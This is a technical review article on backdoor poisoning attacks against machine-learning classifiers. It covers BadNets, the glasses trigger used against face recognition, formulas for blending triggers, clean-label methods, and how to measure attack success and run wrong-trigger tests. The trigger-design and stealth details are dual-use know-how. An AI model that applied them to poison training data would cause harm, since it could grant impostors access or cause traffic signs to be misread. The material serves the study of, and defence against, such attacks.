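# Backdoor poisoning with trigger patterns in training data

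## What backdoor poisoning is

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds a few examples to a model's training data. Each added example carries a pattern, called the trigger, and a label, both chosen by the attacker. The trained model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's label to inputs that carry the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) and *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described the attack at about the same time, both using images. Researchers later extended it to text, audio and malware detection.

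### Classifiers, training sets and test sets

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. In face recognition, the labels are people. Developers collect a training set, which is a large set of labelled inputs, and run an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels, so they don't have to write rules for telling faces apart. The training set D holds N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and labels, and the trained model f_θ turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x).

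Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. A network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a set of numbers (the weights), adds some further numbers, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The arrangement of the layers is the architecture, f, and the numbers that training has to find are the parameters, θ. Gu and colleagues write training as a minimisation:

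θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here the loss L measures how far the prediction for xᵢ is from the label yᵢ, and training searches for the θ that minimizes the total. The sum matters for poisoning because every pair in the training set contributes a term to it, regardless of who supplied the pair or whether its label is true.

After training, the developers try the model on a test set, which consists of labelled inputs that were not used in training. The share that the model gets right is its accuracy. Accuracy is a good guide to the model's behaviour only on inputs like those in the test set. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so a model with a backdoor can pass.

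### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by interfering either during training or after it. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is based on this division. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, usually by inserting or altering training samples, and so changes the model itself.

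Both evasion and backdoor attacks on face recognition have used glasses. Before 2017, Sharif and others printed eyeglass frames that fooled a model nobody had tampered with. Chen and colleagues point out that this evasion attack needed a specially crafted pair for each wearer. Their own attack poisons the training data, so different people can wear the same ordinary pair from a shop.

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, distinguish backdoor attacks from evasion attacks by how much control the attacker has over the pattern. A backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, while an evasion attacker has to compute a pattern that works on a given model, usually a new one for every input. The universal adversarial patch is a middle case, a single computed pattern that fools a clean model on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues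 liken it to a "ghost" backdoor. So someone who pastes a pattern onto a hundred images and sees most of them get the same label has not yet shown that anybody poisoned the model. They also need to compare it with a model trained on clean data. According to the same review, patches usually succeed much less often than triggers, especially when the attacker wants one particular label.

### Lowering accuracy and planting a backdoor

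Poisoning is older than backdoors. NIST dates the first known case to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks on spam filters aimed to make the filters so unreliable that people would stop using them. This kind of attack is usually called indiscriminate poisoning, as in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025). A simple method is label flipping, in which the attacker gives training samples wrong labels and changes nothing else. A backdoor attacker needs the model to keep working, because people won't install a model that fails its tests.

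Two measurements are needed to see what an attack did:

- **Clean accuracy** is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the target label, meaning the label the attacker wants.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) compute the attack success rate only on test images whose true class is not the target. This exclusion matters when there are few classes. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would otherwise have a success rate of around 10%, just from images that already belonged to the target class.

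They also ran label flipping and backdoor poisoning side by side, on a small scale. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and trained three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network. For label flipping they gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a wrong label. For the backdoor they put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of some of the images, at the same three rates, and relabelled those images as class 0. These are the results at 20%, in per cent:

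| Data and model | Accuracy, no poisoning | Accuracy, labels flipped | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95 | 77.95 | 82.00 | 98.67 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.65 | 73.35 | 99.39 |
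| Clothing, random forest | 84.55 | 84.35 | 84.45 | 100 |

The backdoor's attack success rate was at least 96.67% in all eighteen combinations of data, model and poisoning rate. Logistic regression on the digits shows the typical difference between a backdoor and label flipping. Flipping labels lowered its accuracy by seven percentage points, while the backdoor lowered it by a quarter of a point.

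Khan and Abusager conclude that label flipping is visible in standard metrics and that backdoors are comparatively stealthy, but their results are less clear-cut. The random forest lost less than a point of accuracy to label flipping even with a fifth of its labels wrong, while the linear SVM lost more than three points to the backdoor on the clothing images. (With 2,000 test images and a single random seed, differences of under a point could easily be chance.) Accuracy alone therefore can't identify the kind of attack or rule one out. The attack success rate shows whether there is a backdoor, but measuring it requires the trigger.

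"Targeted" has two meanings in this literature. NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) both list targeted poisoning separately from backdoor poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get a few particular inputs wrong and needs no trigger at test time. Chen and colleagues also use "targeted" in their title, but they mean that the attacker chooses a target label, and the attack they describe is a backdoor. Another kind, group-level fairness poisoning, makes a model treat one demographic group worse on ordinary inputs, also without a trigger.

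### The face-recognition door and the formal definition

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that replaces the badge readers on its office doors with a camera and a face-recognition model, which they note Baidu and others were already doing. An insider on the team that collects the training photographs adds a few dozen pictures of people wearing a particular pair of glasses, each labelled with the name of an employee who has access to most of the rooms. The company trains the model as usual, and in tests it recognises the staff as well as it ever did. Later, anyone who knows the secret can put on the glasses and stand in front of the camera, and the system identifies them as that employee. Face recognition has spread a good deal since then. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) mentions its use in smartphones, smart home hubs and Australia's automated border gates.

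The formal version describes the adversary by three things, (yᵗ, k, Σ):

- yᵗ is the target label, here the privileged employee's name.
- k is the trigger, here the glasses. Chen and colleagues call it the key.
- Σ is a function that turns the trigger into a set of inputs, Σ(k). Here that is the set of all photographs of a face wearing those glasses. Any member xᵇ of the set is a triggered input.

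The adversary wants Pr(f_θ(xᵇ) = yᵗ) to be high, say over 90%, for inputs in Σ(k). Experimenters estimate this probability, called the attack success rate, by measuring the fraction of such inputs that the model classifies as yᵗ. A stricter version also requires the model's confidence to pass a threshold, as a real door-entry system might. Accuracy on the clean test set must stay high too.

Σ determines which inputs the success rate is measured on. In the example, Σ puts the glasses on a face, so the backdoor is meant to work for any face that wears them. Chen and colleagues also study a narrower attack in which the trigger is one whole photograph of a face. Σ(k) then holds copies of that photograph with a little random noise, which stands in for the differences between cameras, and the backdoor works for only that face. A 90% success rate on everybody in glasses is therefore a much stronger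 result than 100% on noisy copies of one picture, although the percentages alone would suggest the opposite.

To plant the backdoor by poisoning, the adversary makes n poisoned samples, each an input xᵢᵖ paired with a label. In all the strategies that Chen and colleagues try, the label is the target label. The model then trains on

D_poison = D ∪ {(xᵢᵖ, yᵗ) : i = 1, …, n}, with n ≪ N.

The last condition is that n is far smaller than N. Chen and colleagues report a clean training set of about 600,000 images, to which they added 5 samples for the single-photograph attack and around 50 for the glasses. Even 50 is fewer than one image in ten thousand. Khan and Abusager's lowest poisoning rate was one in twenty, though they altered existing images instead of adding new ones.

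The attacker therefore acts twice, once on the training data and once at test time, when a triggered input has to reach the model. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. This gives a defender two places to stop the attack. Different people can carry out the two steps, and the person wearing the glasses doesn't need access to the company's computers.

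The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means hidden code that lets in anyone who types a secret password. A backdoored network also behaves normally without its secret trigger, but the trigger is less precise than a password. A password check accepts one exact string, whereas a trained network generalises from its examples, so only testing can show whether a pair of glasses similar to the trigger would also activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested this, using what later sections call the wrong-trigger test.

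### The two threat models of 2017

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker does not know the target model's architecture or parameters, has not seen the training set, and can add only a small number of samples to it. Chen and colleagues argue that the attacker needs to compromise only one member of a data-collection team. The same threat model applies when a developer gathers data from outside sources, and Gao and colleagues give examples of datasets that rely on volunteers or on pictures from the internet.

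*BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, considers two scenarios. In the first, the attacker runs the training. A user without the computing power to train a large network sends the architecture and the training data to a cloud service, which returns the parameters. The user doesn't fully trust the service, so she accepts the model only if it reaches a target accuracy a* on a validation set that the service never sees. As long as the model passes this check, the trainer can do anything except change the architecture. It can add samples with false labels, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write in the parameters by hand, but it can't add a second network to detect the trigger. In the second scenario, the user downloads a trained model from an online repository and adapts it to a new task, so the backdoor has to survive the adaptation.

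A malicious trainer can do everything a data contributor can, and more, so an attack that succeeds under the conditions of Chen and colleagues, where the attacker only contributes data, is the stronger result. Those conditions are also better for the defender. A company with a dishonest insider still has the poisoned training set and can search it. A customer who outsourced the training has a clean training set and a suspect model, while the poisoned samples remain on the trainer's machines, so defences that inspect the training data don't help her.

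The attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments also knows a little more than their stated threat model assumes. They split one collection of YouTube video frames into three non-overlapping sets, for training, making poisoned samples and testing. The simulated attacker had never seen the training images, but had plenty of others from the same source, cropped and aligned in the same way. NIST counts access to identically distributed data as "gray-box" knowledge, which lies between full knowledge and none. An insider on the data team would probably have such images, but an outsider might not.

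Some researchers doubt that attackers like this are realistic. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls manipulating the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know nothing about the system they face. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) notes that most backdoor attacks on face recognition assume the attacker at least partly knows and controls the model. The objection is fair when a stranger attacks a finished commercial product, but much weaker when the attacker is an insider, which is the case Chen and colleagues describe.

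NIST agrees that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists three documented cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter around the same time, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, and NIST doesn't describe a trigger in any of the cases.

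## Putting a trigger into the training data

To poison a training set, an attacker or a researcher testing a model must choose the trigger, how to insert it, which images will carry it, and what label those images will get. Most of these choices involve a tradeoff between making the trigger easy for the model to learn and making it hard for a person checking the data to notice.

### A single photograph as the trigger

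The simplest trigger is a whole image, such as a photograph of the attacker's own face. Chen and colleagues define its noisy copies as follows:

Σ_rand(x) = {clip(x + δ) : δ ∈ [−5, 5]^(H×W×3)}

An image H pixels high and W pixels wide has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The noise δ changes every number separately by a random amount of up to 5 in either direction. The clip function sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 95 to 105, and to a person all the noisy copies look like the original.

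The five poisoned samples are copies of this kind, each with the target label. In one run, the samples showed a man and were labelled with the name of a woman from the same dataset. The test used 20 new copies drawn from the same distribution but with different exact values, so a network that had fitted the five could be expected to recognise them.

The noise simulates the variation between real photographs, but it is much smaller. In a new photograph of the same man in different light, or with his head turned, many pixel values would differ from the original by far more than 5.

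### Blending and pasting a pattern

A pattern, unlike a single photograph, can go onto any face. Chen and colleagues tried a cartoon of Hello Kitty, an image of random noise, black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses. They picked the glasses arbitrarily from pictures on the internet and varied their size. They used one of three formulas to combine a pattern k with an ordinary image x.

Blending mixes the pattern into the whole image:

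Π_blend(k, x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The blend ratio α is the weight of the pattern. At 0 the image is unchanged, and at 1 only the pattern remains.

Pasting an accessory changes only the pixels that the accessory covers. R(k) is the set of positions where the picture of the glasses is transparent and the face shows through:

Π_accessory(k, x)ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ if (i, j) is outside R(k), and xᵢⱼ if (i, j) is in R(k)

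The blended accessory mixes the pattern in, but only where the accessory covers the face:

Π_BA(k, x)ᵢⱼ = α·kᵢⱼ + (1 − α)·xᵢⱼ if (i, j) is outside R(k), and xᵢⱼ if (i, j) is in R(k)

The other two formulas are special cases of the blended-accessory formula. If R(k) is empty, no position is transparent, so the mixing applies everywhere and the result is Π_blend. If α is 1, the mixture reduces to kᵢⱼ and the result is Π_accessory. A tester can therefore reproduce all three with one function that takes α and R(k) as settings.

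A pattern blended over the whole image can be very faint, but at test time an attacker standing at a door can't alter every pixel the camera records. Anyone can put on a real pair of glasses, but glasses pasted into the training photographs are plainly visible. The blended accessory method is a compromise in which Chen and colleagues trained on faint glasses, with α at 0.2, and tested with glasses at full strength. The choice of glasses mattered more with this method. The faint black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned samples as the faint sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest this is probably because the frames cover less of the face.

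### Why a faint trigger gets past a reviewer

If a pixel has a value of 100 in the photograph and 250 in the pattern, a blend ratio of 0.2 gives a new value of 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. A ratio of 0.02 gives 0.02 × 250 + 0.98 × 100 = 103.

In general, the value changes by α(k − x). The change is at most 255α, which is 51 at a ratio of 0.2 and about 5 at a ratio of 0.02. A shift of 3 on a scale of 255 is smaller than many of the differences that lighting and image compression produce, and the reviewer has no untouched copy for comparison. The network processes the pixel values directly. If similar small shifts appear in the same places in every poisoned image, it can combine the evidence from thousands of pixels, which a person glancing at one photograph can't do.

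A trigger's visibility depends on its pattern as well as the ratio. At a ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see Hello Kitty as a watermark, while the random pattern was still hard to notice. Each pixel is calculated the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from how neighbouring pixels change together. If a patch of skin has the value 100 throughout, a light area of the cartoon with the value 250 raises the pixels under it by 30, and a black outline lowers those under it by 20, so a viewer sees a bright shape with a dark edge. In the random pattern, each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, so each pixel shifts independently by between −20 and +31. The average shift over the patch is only 5.5, and the result looks like grain.

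The random pattern may not be the better choice for an attacker. Chen and colleagues trained with blend ratios of 0.02 and 0.05 for Hello Kitty, but used 0.1 and 0.2 for the random pattern because the model needed a higher ratio to learn that trigger well. At 0.02, the cartoon changes any pixel value by at most about 5, and it may well be harder to see than noise at 0.2. Their comparison of visibility rests on their own look at example images, and it covers only equal ratios, so it doesn't show which pattern is less visible at the same attack success rate.

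Gao and colleagues also consider invisible triggers a poor choice for attacks through a camera, because they are unlikely to survive changes in angle, distance and light. They add that such a trigger resembles added noise, so some defences designed for evasion attacks, such as noise reduction, may also work against it. The same trade-off exists outside images. The equivalent of transparency is how loud the trigger is in audio, and whether the sentence keeps its meaning in text. For models that process source code, researchers have used dead code as the trigger, meaning statements that don't affect what the program does.

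### Patches on digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues pasted small patches at full strength. In the notation above, α is 1 and R(k) is everything outside the patch. Their digit experiments used the MNIST images and a standard network that classified 99.5% of clean test digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. That makes the task easier than it would be on photographs, where bright corner pixels are not unusual.

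They tried two rules for labeling the triggered images. One rule gave triggered images of a chosen digit i the label of another digit j. They tested all 90 pairs of i and j with the single-pixel trigger, and the model missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the triggered images. Its error on clean digits stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

Under the other rule, called all-to-all, each triggered digit got the label of the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger became a 4. The network therefore had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. It missed the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%.

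These results are nearly perfect, but the conditions favored the attacker. When Gu and colleagues varied the share of training images that carried the trigger, they never went below a tenth. In some runs they also had to change the step size and the batch size (the number of images the algorithm processes at once) before training would converge. An attacker has to control the training to make those changes, so someone who only contributes data can't make them.

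The traffic-sign experiments were closer to a real application. The dataset had 8,612 images of US roads, with a box marking each sign, and the network had to find the signs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues used the boxes to place the patch at the bottom of the sign and to scale it to the sign's size. They couldn't tilt it to match the sign, because the data didn't record the angle. Stop signs with the patch got the label "speed limit". The results, in per cent:

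| | Clean model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues describe the poisoned models' average accuracy on clean images as comparable with the clean model's, which is true for the yellow square and the flower. But the averages obscure a larger drop for speed-limit signs, the attack's target class. All three poisoned models were worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, and the one with the bomb lost twelve points. Anyone testing a suspect model should therefore check clean accuracy class by class.

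In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each sign with the trigger a random wrong label. The poisoned model classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square correctly. The clean model classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, eight points lower than without the square. So the sticker covering the sign caused a small part of the damage, and the poisoning caused nearly all the rest. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which suggests the attack could work on real signs, though they tested only one.

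BadNets also tested whether the backdoor would survive if another developer adapted the model. The researchers kept the early layers of a poisoned US network, which pick out visual features, and retrained the later layers on clean Swedish signs. The adapted network got 74.9% of clean signs right and 61.6% of triggered ones. A network adapted from a clean US model got 72.7% of clean signs right and 70.2% of triggered ones. The abstract reports a larger drop of 25%, but the researchers got that figure after multiplying the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20. An attacker would need direct access to the model to do that and couldn't do it by contributing data.

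A full-strength patch is simple to make and easy for a network to learn. It is also obvious to anyone who opens the image. That doesn't matter when the attacker trains the model, but it is a weakness when the attacker hands the images to someone else's data team.

### The images that carry the trigger

Chen and colleagues reserved face images of many different people for making poisoned samples, and drew their carrier images from this set at random. This variety helps the attacker because the pattern is then the main thing the poisoned images have in common. If every carrier showed the same person, the model could learn to link the target label to that person's face instead of the glasses.

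When Chen and colleagues used real glasses as the trigger instead of pictures of glasses, they found that digitally edited training images were not enough. They also had to include photographs of people wearing the glasses. Taking these photographs is more work than editing images, and the attacker needs the trigger as a physical object before training starts.

Gu and colleagues chose images at random from the training set and added copies with the trigger, leaving the originals in place. The model then trains on the same digit twice, once without the bright pixel and with the true label, and once with the pixel and the attacker's label. Because the two images differ only in the trigger, the model should easily learn to associate it with the attacker's label. However, a search for near-duplicates with different labels would find these pairs. Other experimenters, including Khan and Abusager,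 avoid the duplicates by replacing the original image with the triggered one.

Attackers usually choose which images to poison at random, according to *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), although some newer methods select the images most useful to poison. The attacker can also take these images from a single class. Gao and colleagues distinguish class-agnostic backdoors, where the trigger works on inputs from any class, from class-specific ones, where it works only on certain classes. Most attacks in the literature are class-agnostic, like the glasses that should work on any face.

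### False labels

The attacker's remaining choice is whether to change the labels of the samples that carry the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) distinguishes the two options by where those samples come from. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger into samples from other classes and changes their labels to the target label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts it into samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

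The pattern attacks of Chen and colleagues are dirty-label because they put one person's name on photographs of randomly chosen people. The false label makes the trigger easy to learn, since the strangers' faces don't help the model predict the privileged employee's name and the glasses are the only feature it can reliably use. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks, and found it very effective with only 75 poisoned images.

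The same false label can reveal the attack. Anyone who reads a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech" will suspect a mistake, even if they don't notice the trigger. Turner and colleagues tested how well a simple program could help find such mistakes. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to check a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. For each image they computed the loss, which is high when the classifier assigns the given label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random selection of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average.

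Making the trigger fainter doesn't solve this problem. A pattern blended at a ratio of 0.02 may be invisible, but the photograph still shows the wrong person. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that invisible triggers help the attacker little if the label still contradicts the image. This objection is weaker for faces than for birds and trucks, because a reviewer who doesn't know the employees would have to compare each photograph with others under the same name to notice the mismatch.

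### Correct labels

An attacker could try to avoid suspicion by putting the trigger only on images that belong to the target class. In the office example, these would be photographs of the privileged employee wearing the glasses. But the model can already recognise her by her face, so it is unlikely to learn to rely on the glasses.

Turner and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 by adding Gu and colleagues' black-and-white corner patch to correctly labelled images and changing nothing else. Even with the patch on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

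Their solution was to make the carriers hard to classify, so that the model would need the trigger after all. They did this in two ways:

- They used a generative adversarial network, which produces images from short lists of numbers. They found the list that came closest to reproducing a given image, moved it part of the way towards the list for an image of another class, and generated a new image from the result. They limited the move to a fifth of the way, so that a bird would still look like a bird.
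- They used the method of evasion attacks on the training images. With a separate, already trained model, they searched for the small change that would most increase the model's loss: x_adv = arg max L(x′, y, θ), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε on the changes was 300, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so this allows a change of about 5 per value if the changes are spread evenly. In both cases they then added the trigger and kept the true label.

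The evasion method worked better. With 75 poisoned images, its attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes, and all the images that Turner and colleagues inspected still matched their labels. Clean accuracy didn't visibly change except when they poisoned every image of the target class. The model then relied on the trigger so completely that it got the whole class wrong when the trigger was absent.

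Turner and colleagues made the attack more practical with two further changes. First, they made the patch fainter by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, such as 16, instead of painting the pixels black or white. A value of 100 then becomes 116 or 84. With the fainter patch, 75 images were no longer enough, but 300 were. Second, they repeated the patch in all four corners. Randomly flipping and cropping training images, a common practice called data augmentation, had made a patch in a single corner almost useless. The four-corner version still worked, and augmentation even raised its success rate, but it gives a reviewer more altered pixels to notice.

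In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the model's architecture and training procedure and had access to data like the victim's. Chen and colleagues allow their attacker much less. When Turner and colleagues made the changes using a model with a different architecture, trained on a different dataset, the attack was weaker but still beat the plain version with correct labels.

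### Later clean-label methods

Most later methods also need extra resources. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten earlier clean-label attacks and finds that nine depend on training a model or optimising the poisoned images. For most of the optimised attacks it timed, preparing the images took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (about a quarter of an hour to more than a day). The exception, SIG, adds a fixed wave pattern and needs no training, but it performs poorly when few images are poisoned.

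Yang and colleagues looked for a fixed pattern that a model would learn easily. Their idea is that a trigger should stand out from the ways in which natural images vary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so they searched for the pattern g, with values between −1 and 1, that maximises

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The left-hand sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Each squared difference is largest when one neighbour is 1 and the other is −1. On a grid, every pair can reach that maximum at once only if the values alternate like the squares of a chessboard. The attacker adds this pattern at low strength, for example 10, so that values of 100 become alternately 110 and 90. The derivation shows that the pattern is the best solution to this formula. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that whether a network will learn it best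 is a separate question, which they tested by experiment.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, and limited the change to any pixel value to 10 for nearly all the methods. The checkerboard had an attack success rate of 95.72%, compared with 0.57% for the method of Turner and colleagues and 10.18% for the best earlier method under the same limit. A clean model gave the target label to only 5.20% of images with the checkerboard, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the checkerboard's success. The low rate for Turner and colleagues' method is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because their own faint trigger had already failed with 75 images. The checkerboard did less well on some architectures. With the same 20 images, its success rate on a small vision transformer was 35.77%.

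Clean-label poisoning can add the trigger only to images of the target class, and there may not be many. The poisoning rate is usually reported for the whole training set, so it can look low even when much of the target class is poisoned. On a dataset of 100 classes taken from ImageNet, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images, which is 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the 1,300 images in the target class. An attacker would need to control a large part of what the developer collects for that class, and a reviewer who examined the class by itself would have a good chance of opening a poisoned image.

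An attacker can also leave every image untouched and change only the labels. The trigger is then a feature that already occurs in some images, and the attacker relabels the images that have it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, used a generative model to find suitable features. Earlier attacks of this kind needed so many false labels that clean accuracy tended to drop noticeably, but Xu and colleagues report a loss of less than one percentage point. A reviewer will find no signs of editing in the images, though the labels are still false. The attacker is also limited to features already in the data, whereas Chen and colleagues could freely choose glasses as their trigger.

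## Measuring whether the model learned the backdoor

Adding poisoned samples to a training set doesn't guarantee a backdoor. There may be too few of them, or the trigger may be too faint for the model to learn. To find out, a tester trains two models with the same architecture and settings, one on the clean set D and one on D_poison, and compares them on the same images. If the attack has worked as intended, the tester will find that:

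1. On ordinary test images, the two models have nearly the same clean accuracy.
2. On test images with the trigger, the poisoned model usually gives the target label and the clean model rarely does.
3. On test images with some other pattern, neither model gives the target label often. This is the wrong-trigger test.

### Leaving out the target class

The formula that Turner and colleagues give for the attack success rate leaves out images of the target class:

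Pr[f_θ(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target]

Here T is the function that adds the trigger, and y is the image's true label. A good model assigns the target label to images of the target class whether or not they contain the trigger.

Including test examples that already belong to the target class inflates the measured success rate. If they make up a share q of the test set and the model still classifies them correctly, a true success rate of p is measured as q + (1 − q)p. With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1, so a trigger that works half the time scores 55%, and one that works 93% of the time scores 93.7%. The inflation is largest for weak attacks. It is negligible when there are many classes: with 1,283 equally common people, the number in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, q is less than 0.1%.

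### Showing the triggered images to the clean model

Suppose a tester puts the trigger on 1,000 test images, none from the target class. The poisoned model gives the target label to 930 of them, an attack success rate of 93.0%, and the clean model gives it to 12, a baseline of 1.2%. At least 918 images therefore get the target label only from the poisoned model. The margin of error on the 93% is about 1.6 points either way, so the tester can safely report a backdoor.

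If the clean model had given the target label to 900 of the images, the pattern would be working like a universal adversarial patch, and the poisoned model's 93% would be little evidence of a backdoor.

The baseline can also be well above zero because two classes look alike. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured it for a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 that changes only the labels of training images. They trained a model on clean labels and tested it on 1,000 triggered images from the class under attack. It classified 0.1% of the trucks as deer, but 6.1% of the dogs as cats. The poisoned models' success rates were 99.73% for trucks and 94.67% for dogs, so there was clearly a backdoor in both cases. But if the success rate on dogs were still 6% after removing the poisoned samples and retraining, that would not be a sign that part of the backdoor had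 survived.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) corrects for ordinary errors in another way, by measuring success only on inputs that the poisoned model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This excludes dogs that the model already took for cats, but not dogs that any model would take for cats once a patch covers part of the animal, so the comparison with a clean model is still needed.

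### Trying other patterns

The wrong-trigger test measures how specific the backdoor is. Suppose the trigger is a pair of glasses, and the tester puts a different pair on the same 1,000 faces. If the poisoned model gives the target label to 10 of them, it must have learned something specific to the original pair. If it gives the target label to 600, it has learned something broader, perhaps any dark shape around the eyes. That is still a backdoor, but people wearing other glasses could trigger it by accident, so someone would probably notice it.

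The wrong-trigger rate depends heavily on which patterns the tester tries. For a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, a similar pair of sunglasses is a harder test than a scarf. The number of patterns also matters, and testing more faces doesn't make up for having too few patterns. If a quarter of all glasses could activate a backdoor, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of ten randomly chosen pairs would activate it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that patterns other than the planted trigger can often make the model output the target label, so a wrong-trigger rate of 0% applies only to the patterns tested.

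### How Chen and colleagues set up their test

Chen and colleagues used the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, which consists of aligned face frames from 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. The test set had ten images of each person, or 12,830 in total. They also give 600,000 as the size of the training set, but it must have been somewhat smaller, because they took the test images and the carriers for the poisoned samples from the same total.

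Their main model was DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. They shrank each image to 47 × 55 pixels and trained the network from scratch for 450 rounds, called epochs. Some people had far more images than others, so the researchers drew 90 images of each person in every epoch.

This balancing affects how often the model trains on poisoned samples. If the target person has 100 training images and the attacker adds 57, more than a third of the images under that name are poisoned. If the target person has 1,000, the share is about one in twenty. People usually quote the poisoned share of the whole training set, which is less than one in ten thousand in both cases. Chen and colleagues chose target labels at random, so the share under the target name probably varied between their experiments.

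The paper counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, and otherwise treated the model as unsure. This threshold makes a high attack success rate harder to reach. The wrong-trigger test dropped the threshold because it would have made the desired low rate easier to reach. Because of the threshold, the paper's attack success rates aren't directly comparable with those from experiments that accept the model's top answer regardless of its probability.

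The clean model's accuracy was 97.83%, or about 280 mistakes on the test set. The models poisoned with a single photograph scored between 97.50% and 97.85%, and those poisoned with glasses between 97.50% and 98.00%. These differences are too small to raise suspicion. But overall accuracy is a poor check on the target person, who has only ten test images, because getting all ten wrong would lower it by less than 0.08 percentage points.

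Chen and colleagues don't report how often the clean model gave the target label to triggered images. Their wrong-trigger test partly makes up for this. If the target person often wore sunglasses on camera, for example, even a clean model might give that name to other people in sunglasses. But then the wrong sunglasses should also have produced the target label, and the wrong-trigger rate was always 0% in their tests. They show one wrong pair of reading glasses and one wrong pair of sunglasses as examples, but don't say how many they tried.

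### Results with one photograph

Chen and colleagues ran the single-photograph attack ten times with five poisoned samples, each time testing the model on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. The attack success rate was 100% every time, with the model's confidence close to 1. When they tested with a different photograph in place of the trigger, the rate was 0%.

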